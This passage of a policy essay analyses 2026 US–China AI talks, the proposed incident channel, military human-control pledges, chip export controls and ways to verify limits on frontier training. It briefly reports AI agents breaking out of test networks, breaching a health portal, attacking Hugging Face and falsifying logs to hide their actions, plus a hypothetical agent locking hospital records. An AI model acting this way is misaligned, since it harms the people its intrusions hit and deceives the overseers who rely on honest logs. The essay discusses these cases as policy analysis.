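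The promise was also easy to make. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and nobody had shown that China planned to let a machine decide. The Lima wording also doesn't limit the use of AI to detect an attack or to advise a leader during one. Both governments could keep the promise and still start a flash war of the kind Critch describes, if people acted on a machine's false alarm.

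### New talks under Trump

The next publicly reported government exchange on AI came 28 months after Geneva. Trade dominated relations in between, and Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce in South Korea in October 2025. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

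That spring, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's abilities made a shared danger easier to picture. Both countries run their banks and power grids on software with undiscovered flaws, and both would suffer if criminals got a similar system. That would have been a good reason to talk, but it's unclear from the timing alone how much Mythos influenced the two presidents.

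Former American officials gave Chow a less cooperative reason for the talks, which was that Washington would gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That reason may help to persuade sceptics in Congress, since it doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible.

The talks took four months to begin. When a journalist asked on 7 September whether the two countries would hold an AI dialogue within weeks, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that they were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026).

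The exchange then took place during the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news group, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the chairs. Both men mainly handle economic policy. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the discussion as candid, in-depth and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed.

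Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Some headlines called it simply the first AI dialogue, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. The same round of talks also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

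Responsibility for AI seems to have moved within the Chinese government. The foreign ministry was in charge in 2024. When a journalist asked its spokesperson Mao Ning on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, she suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Because Bessent and He are senior, meet often and have direct access to their presidents, adding AI to their trade talks means the two countries no longer need to arrange separate talks on it. But it also makes AI one more thing to bargain over. China could offer to discuss AI accidents in return for lower tariffs, or the United States could cancel an AI meeting because of a dispute about minerals. Once again, neither side put an AI safety specialist in charge.

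### One agreement with two names

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening the White House published a fact sheet, which Berkowitz described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's version appeared the next day in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two accounts match closely except in what they call the technology:

| | White House | Xinhua |
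|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | a dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Warning line | a channel for SI incidents | a channel for AI-related incidents |

According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua used only "AI". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which stopped short of adopting it.

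The dispute over the name is mostly harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if some officials took the American name literally and thought the dialogue covered only systems far more capable than people. They would then exclude cases such as an ordinary model helping criminals shut down a port.

More seriously, both governments have also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz notes. If Washington thought the channel covered a runaway commercial model and Beijing thought it covered only military systems, Washington could take China's silence about a commercial accident as a sign of guilt. The two sides therefore need to agree on a list of incidents before the channel can ease tensions.

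The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

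Neither government promised to slow down, test or limit any AI system. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### A speech, a chip rule and a summit

On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave rather different accounts of the talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level conversations had taken place and each side had heard the other's views, but "we don't have anything to announce on it" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

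Bessent said more that evening at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his message as competing while working together to reduce risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

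Sharing test methods would be the most substantial proposal from either government in these talks, because it would involve the companies' models. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and his prepared text didn't commit China to anything. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful handling of disagreements. He doesn't appear to have repeated Bessent's list.

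Six days later, on Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The main change bars Chinese developers from renting the best processors in data centres outside China. The new rules also target chip smuggling, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

The rules could greatly reduce China's access to advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which reports those estimates, adds that much depends on enforcement. If the rules were perfectly enforced, China could lose up to two fifths of the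 computing power it was expected to have, unless it found replacements. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the controls economic coercion and said they departed from what the two sides had agreed, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片* (2026). The commerce ministry also said the rules broke the presidents' understandings, and threatened unspecified countermeasures. Nothing in the American or Chinese accounts of September's AI agreement forbids new chip controls, so the complaints presumably refer to the trade truce.

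China's actions were milder than its language. On 24 November it extended its suspension of limits on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient because American agencies have "different practices", and that it could still act later.

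Zhou's explanation flatters Trump by blaming departments rather than him, but it also points to a real difficulty in dealing with Washington. The Treasury was leading talks to reduce mistrust about AI while the Commerce Department was cutting off computing power. In Armstrong's terms, Commerce was widening the capability gap but perhaps also raising the enmity that Bessent's talks might have lowered.

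The presidents met anyway in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump they should jointly guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). They also agreed to write an action plan for what both now call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, and Xi said communication between their teams should keep pace, according to Global Times.

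Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way meeting the same day, and the three leaders issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, but not AI.

### A promise about military AI that only Washington announced

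On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a new agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

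No written statement released after the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout refers to human control of AI in general and does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since presidents sometimes agree on things that their staff leave out of the readout, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment.

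Taken literally, Bessent's version would cover far more than the Lima promise does and be much harder to apply. In one sentence, he referred to both "any" military decision and "major" actions. A rule about "any" military decision would affect the warship guns that can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about "major" actions might not affect those guns, but someone would have to decide what counts as major. For example, a swarm of a thousand drones could count as one major action or a thousand minor ones.

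He also didn't explain what it means for a human to be involved. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Both militaries have reasons to interpret the promise loosely. A person who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved but has little chance to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. He supports limits and warned that without them, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for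 an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

As a non-binding statement, the claim is weaker than the Lima promise. Xi has made no public promise about conventional weapons, so he would have little to explain if China deployed a fully autonomous one.

On 20 November, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails" and wanted moderate safety regulation, Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026) for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to China's government. Trump added that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Neither he nor Bessent named a specific rule for AI companies.

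### Whether the November meeting took place

The September agreement set a deadline that outsiders could check. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next meeting of the AI dialogue as due that month. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that their teams were working out the agenda and who would attend. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the date.

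English and Chinese news coverage up to 4 December does not show whether the two sides held, postponed or cancelled the meeting. Governments sometimes hold technical talks without announcing them, and Rubio's remarks suggest that this had already happened in the autumn. But both countries had publicised the September exchange within days, so the lack of an announcement is more consistent with a delay than with a successful meeting.

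The US government might argue that it met the deadline in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. But the presidents also had tariffs, chips and nuclear weapons to discuss, and a short conversation between them is a poor substitute for a day of work by people who can recognize an AI incident.

Military officers from the two countries also held their annual talks on safety at sea in Shanghai on 18–20 November, overlapping with the summit. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation" of China or a change of regime. In the models' terms, he was trying to lower Beijing's estimate of how bad losing would be. But he gave up nothing by saying so, and the remark came two weeks after the chip rule. A military memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing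 had revealed after Xi's September visit, was still unfinished. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American government.

Relations over technology were getting worse by 4 December, when Guo accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. These controls might keep some dangerous tools away from criminals abroad, which Washington would presumably welcome, but they would also make it harder for foreigners to examine Chinese models.

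Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, where Rubio expected AI to come up. AI would have to share time with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### What unofficial meetings contributed

Scholars, retired officials and AI researchers from the two countries have met more regularly than their governments. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security, which has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary matters because two governments can easily sign up to different words for the same thing, as the argument over "super intelligence" shows.

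In March 2024 a group of scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI systems that are much more specific than any official US–China text on AI. The group, which included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, said that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.

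These meetings have probably helped to maintain ideas and personal contacts through the 28 months between official exchanges. It is much harder to show that they caused any government decision. Participants speak only for themselves and tend to favour cooperation already. Chinese participants must also be careful about going far beyond official positions. Since the September agreement, experts have turned to what the official dialogue should do next. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers one such discussion, at a Brookings event in October.

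### Which steps changed what anyone did

The November chip rule, a unilateral US measure, changed behaviour more clearly than any agreement did. After it, Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese labs would have to rely more on domestic chips. Gulf News mentions reports that the rule has slowed the development of some Chinese models. If so, Washington slowed part of China's AI industry in the same month that it was supposed to be discussing shared risks with Beijing. The slowdown won't necessarily make those models safer, since a company short of computing power may cut its safety testing first.

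The AI talks have mainly changed which officials meet each other. Senior officials discussed AI risks in September, and the subject is now part of a trade process that neither side wants to abandon. China continued that process after the chip rule, whereas it had cut off military contacts after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. It may have kept talking more because of tariffs and Xi's wish for calm before a party congress in 2027 than because of any worry about AI.

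The Lima promise, Xi's remarks on human control and Bessent's claim about military decisions are still only statements. None requires a company to test, delay or withhold a model, or gives either side a way to check what the other's armed forces are doing. The Lima promise is the strongest of the three because both governments wrote it down, but they were promising to continue what they were apparently already doing.

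The incident channel could still change how a crisis unfolds, if it opens. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. By 4 December, 70 days after the White House announced the channel, there was no public sign that it had opened. By comparison, the Moscow–Washington hotline opened 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement for it.

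## What the talks could cover, and how promises could be checked

The September agreement says only that the AI dialogue will cover risks and benefits, so officials still have to decide what to discuss. Outside experts have proposed agendas that range from comparing ways to test models to stopping work on superintelligence. The more an agreement restricts a country, the more that country could gain by cheating and the more closely its rival would have to check.

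### Comparing ways to test models

The least demanding proposal is for each side to describe how it tests models for dangerous abilities before release. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares these tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI tests are new, complicated and mostly not standardised. Models also change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. He would begin with red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Both countries could contribute, since Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

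MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest a short list of dangers, including models that help hackers, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose mistakes could badly damage critical infrastructure. An article from Tsinghua University proposes a similar structure, with separate categories for misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, and wider risks to society. In MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, neither government would give anything up in return for the other's information, so the meetings wouldn't be negotiations. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because it thought its own security required it, whatever the other did.

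Since neither side promises to restrain itself, neither can gain by secretly breaking its word. One side could still listen carefully and offer nothing, but the other would probably notice after a meeting or two. Sheehan argues that a dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. That is some evidence of what its government might do, though it doesn't guarantee action. Judging this requires experts in both delegations, and neither government has an obvious place to find them. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, and Beijing lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks.

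Some details are too dangerous to share. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how their testers get models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A test of whether a model can help design a virus, for example, may contain correct answers on how to do it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But developers can't measure safety that precisely, and many techniques that make a model follow instructions better also make it a better product.

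The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, proposing that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build it into the open-weight models people download worldwide.

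Access to the models themselves is a harder subject. Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such requests out of the talks. Chinese testers therefore can't repeat American tests on the models that worry Washington most. But testers from both countries could run the same tests on an open-weight model and compare their results.

The main objection is that better tests wouldn't slow anyone down and might make racing more attractive. In the simplified example of two equal rivals, with W at 1 and C at 5, suppose that shared methods cut the risk from racing from 15% to 5%. If both sides race anyway, the value of the outcome to each rises from −0.33 to about 0.23. But racing alone is now worth 0.70, more than the 0.50 from a mutual pause, so each side gains by racing even if the other pauses, and the trust game becomes a prisoner's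 dilemma. Sharing test methods therefore helps most if the race continues, and it doesn't replace an agreement to slow down.

People who have negotiated with China also doubt how much even modest talks can achieve. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former diplomat, reports a poll of 13 experts who rated twelve topics for importance and chance of progress. The seven former American officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six experts who take part in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Weapons of mass destruction and misuse by non-state groups scored well on the two measures combined, because the two governments' interests mostly agree there. Kimmel found all 13 experts through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll is only a rough guide.

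### A channel for warning of incidents

The incident channel would be more demanding because a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure while it was still happening. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. The cause could be a malfunction, misuse, unexpected behaviour or tampering. They would exclude slow declines in a model's performance and separately handle attacks that clearly come from the other government.

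They would make the channel voluntary and put it in civilian agencies, because political disputes often interrupt military contacts. The US State Department could run it with CAISI, which already tests models for the government. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to get to know one another and check that the system worked.

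Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal and usually required by law, from information sharing, which is continuous and depends on relationships. The channel would need both, with companies legally required to report to their own governments and the governments voluntarily sharing information with each other.

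In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings modelled on the two countries' maritime talks. Officials would use them to agree on definitions and notification procedures, and to review each incident.

### An invented case: an AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a copy of an office network. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a hospital's computers in Chengdu and locks the patient records. Doctors postpone operations, and the hospital's engineers can see only that the intrusion comes from American IP addresses. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

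The company's engineers notice at two in the morning. Its lawyers may want to delay reporting, because the hospital could later use an early report against the company in court. A legal duty to report within an hour or two would settle the argument, especially if the law also reduced penalties for companies that reported promptly. Elmgren and Koh admit that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel now because those systems might take too long to mature.

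Even an honest company could get the facts wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A first report should therefore separate what engineers have confirmed from what they only suspect.

American officials must then decide whether to warn China. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh's definition needs an urgent, large-scale response. The three rules would give different answers:

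| What the agent does | Warn after any unauthorised access | Warn after serious harm | Warn if the response must be urgent and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in, but engineers stop it before it does any damage | Yes | No | No |
| Locks one hospital's records for a day | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Spreads to hospitals in several provinces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A low threshold could swamp duty officers with trivial messages, but a high one could leave the hospital's engineers looking for an attacker when the Americans already know that a runaway program is the cause. One solution is to use an urgent line for harm in progress and a routine bulletin for near misses. The framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* also grades harm, on a five-level scale, but it treats a near miss as grounds for an alert if it reveals a danger that other developers or countries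 might face.

The American duty officer could send the time of the break-in, the addresses it came from and instructions for blocking it, and say whether the company had switched the agent off, without handing over the model or explaining how the company trained it. Deciding whether to describe the software flaw that the agent used is harder, because a description would help the hospital close the gap but could also show Chinese spies a way into American networks that use the same software. The officer could send the blocking instructions immediately and report the flaw to the software's maker to repair. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected such information.

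Chinese engineers could compare the message with the hospital's own records. A match wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident, because an attacker would know the same details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it's unclear how either government could assure the other that it wasn't attacking in such a case. Helping to stop the agent and restore the records would be more convincing than an explanation, because an attacker who helped would lose most of the benefit of the attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that if an agent gets into nuclear command systems instead, the message should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

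Both governments would benefit if accidents weren't mistaken for attacks, which is the main reason to expect them to use the channel. But either might stay silent to protect a company or to hide what its models can do. The hospital would discover the break-in anyway, and investigators might eventually trace it to the company. Chinese officials would then have to work out whether Washington had hidden the accident or had never known about it. A strict reporting law at home would make ignorance a less believable excuse.

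The most obvious objection to relying on the channel is that China has a record of not answering calls. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel also depends on a developer seeing what its system is doing. If criminals ran a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers, the developer would see nothing, and both governments might have nothing to report.

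### Limits on military use

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons or major military operations restricts how armed forces use AI, without limiting how capable AI becomes. So far the two governments have exchanged only declarations. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint on nuclear decisions in 2024 depended on the other's. They had to negotiate only when and how the governments would announce it. A government that doesn't want a machine to start a nuclear war has reason to keep that promise even if its rival breaks it.

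With conventional weapons, though, if one side's drones wait for a person to approve each shot and the other side's don't, the slower side may lose. Each government therefore has a reason to break a promise to require human approval if it expects the other to break it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire thinks nuclear decisions are probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly restrict.

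The main objection is that outsiders could rarely detect a breach. A drone that chooses its own target looks the same as one a person is steering, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. If drones kept attacking after jamming had cut their radio links, that would suggest nobody was controlling them, but the fighting would already have started. Each army could record who approved every strike, but it could also alter the records and would be unlikely to show them to an enemy.

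Vague wording makes a breach even harder to identify. Bessent's rule, as Reuters reported it in The Straits Times, is that nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved". A single approval at the start might satisfy that rule.

Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. Godek and Elmgren suggest adapting existing defence channels to military AI in the physical world. For example, the two navies could agree to keep uncrewed boats a certain distance from crewed ships. Sailors would see any violation themselves, as they did under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They still wouldn't know whether a person or a program was steering, but the rule would make a faulty program less likely to start a fight.

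### Chips in return for safety

In a larger bargain, Washington would let Chinese companies buy or rent more advanced chips, and Beijing would require stricter safety testing or hold back dangerous open-weight models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. Anyone following the trade can eventually find out whether licences have led to deliveries.

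Such a deal might also convince Beijing that Washington doesn't intend to keep China weak. In Armstrong's formula, a leader with a gap of 0.3 and a rival whose enmity is 0.8 can maintain a safety level of about 0.38. If chip sales narrowed the gap to 0.25 but lowered enmity to 0.5, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.5. If enmity fell only to 0.7, it would drop slightly, to about 0.36. The case for the bargain therefore depends on how much the chip sales would reduce enmity.

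Many American experts who favour talks reject this trade. Sheehan thinks making AI safe requires a sustained desire to do it, and that a half-hearted concession to another country won't work. If Chinese officials wanted only to bargain over chips, he would walk away. McGuire objects that the United States would be helping China catch up and then hoping it behaved well.

The two sides' concessions are also hard to match, because Washington can't take chips back once a company has them, while Beijing could relax its safety rules at any time or enforce them too weakly to matter. The United States could reduce this problem by selling chips in small batches or renting out computing power, since an American provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access. But Beijing wants to avoid relying on a supply that Washington can cut off. The Fudan article says that China is unlikely to build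 critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or insecure.

Washington's earlier offer shows that China won't accept chips on just any terms. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan's article appeared. The rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Chinese companies also had alternatives, since domestic chips made up more than 41% of shipments in China's market in 2025. Access to the overseas data centres that Washington closed to Chinese developers in November would be a more tempting offer, but it would also do more to narrow the American lead.

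Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. That will be difficult because Bessent and He Lifeng handle trade as well as AI. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls, and its officials should negotiate with friendly members of Trump's team before the Miami summit. Chinese negotiators may therefore bring up chips even if they aren't on the agenda.

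### Limits on development

The most demanding agreements would restrict how capable each country's AI can become. McGuire would not seek one yet, because he argues that the US can't get an effective agreement while China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. He would first close the gaps in the export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that even modest limits on American AI would then give China a reason to negotiate. He also expects China to comply, because superior American systems could detect and punish cheating.

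Roussel and colleagues' model gives a reason to doubt the first part of this plan. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, if the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.2, the harm a catastrophe must do before the follower would join a mutual pause rises from about 2.8 to 3.6. A follower that expects to lose has less to gain from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. The model leaves out the punishment that McGuire relies on, so it doesn't refute him. But his plan also needs an American government that would accept limits after gaining a two-year lead, and there's little sign of one.

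The Center for American Progress wants discussion of limits to start now, with a working group on slowing frontier development and a narrow definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. That phrase comes from a Chinese state television post that set two conditions for talks: both sides should separate such threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits.

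The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has largely met the second condition. US export controls kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. In September Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". If that was his real reason, he was describing a trust game, and credible Chinese restraint could change his answer.

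*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, recommends talking but signing nothing, citing two earlier treaties. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street fears that an AI agreement would fail in both ways, because a research programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them.

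A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, tries to answer that objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a council led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades. The limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

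| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could still use R1. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging marker for frontier systems in South Korean and Chinese rules, which is about a hundred times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

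The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Without that ban, developers could get around the limits by finding more efficient methods, since the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. A country that built superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, and other countries might ultimately disrupt its project.

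Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggest starting with small confidence-building steps. Governments would have the strongest reason to comply if they believed that any superintelligence, including their own, would probably escape control. The less they believed this, the more the agreement would depend on catching cheats.

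### Counting chips and watching data centres

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could therefore start with factory records and follow each new chip to a data centre. Chips would serve roughly the purpose that tonnage served for battleships, although R Street says AI has no equivalent of tonnage.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to count. Suppose records show that a country has a million chips, and inspectors find 970,000. The other 30,000 may have broken or been smuggled abroad, or they may be running in a secret data centre. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. If all 30,000 were working, they could reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations in a little over nine hours, and 10²⁶ in about 39 days. Because even a count that is 97% complete could miss a serious project,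 Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for existing chips with the help of sales records, whistleblowers and data on electricity use.

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but about a week to reach 10²². The rule would therefore do much more to prevent forbidden training runs than to stop people from doing smaller runs without the required approval.

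It would also become weaker as methods improved. If the number of operations needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, five chips could do after one year what 16 can do at the start. After three years, a single chip would be more than enough. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and doubt that monitoring them would be possible or desirable.

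Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is being used for. Satellites can show the building and its cooling equipment, and electricity records can show roughly how hard the machines are working. But training a new model and answering millions of customers both use a lot of power. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might one day distinguish the two, but they are at an early stage. Until they are ready, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. They would also need the right to visit suspected undeclared sites, because a government that cheats won't declare its secret data centre.

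Research is even harder to monitor, since a new idea may exist only in one person's head. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make general AI more capable. Inspectors could interview these people and check that any permitted training used approved methods, but they might still miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

Their draft concentrates on training. They admit that controlling how people run finished models would require more intrusive measures, which would become necessary if existing models could do much of the work of AI research. This difficulty is already arising. The Center for American Progress reports that a leading developer says its models have begun helping to build their successors.

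Inspectors also couldn't prevent a country from openly leaving the agreement. Japan needed years to build a fleet after renouncing the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, but a country with 100,000 monitored chips could expel the inspectors and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. That wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, but it would leave other countries little time to respond. Scher and colleagues think it might take a decade or more to start again if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue to use today's AI.

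### How much inspection each side could tolerate

Even perfect inspection methods might not lead to an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that they endanger the inspected country. In many rivalries, no level of inspection does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi leaders had reason to fear that inspectors searching for banned weapons would also learn how to attack the regime.

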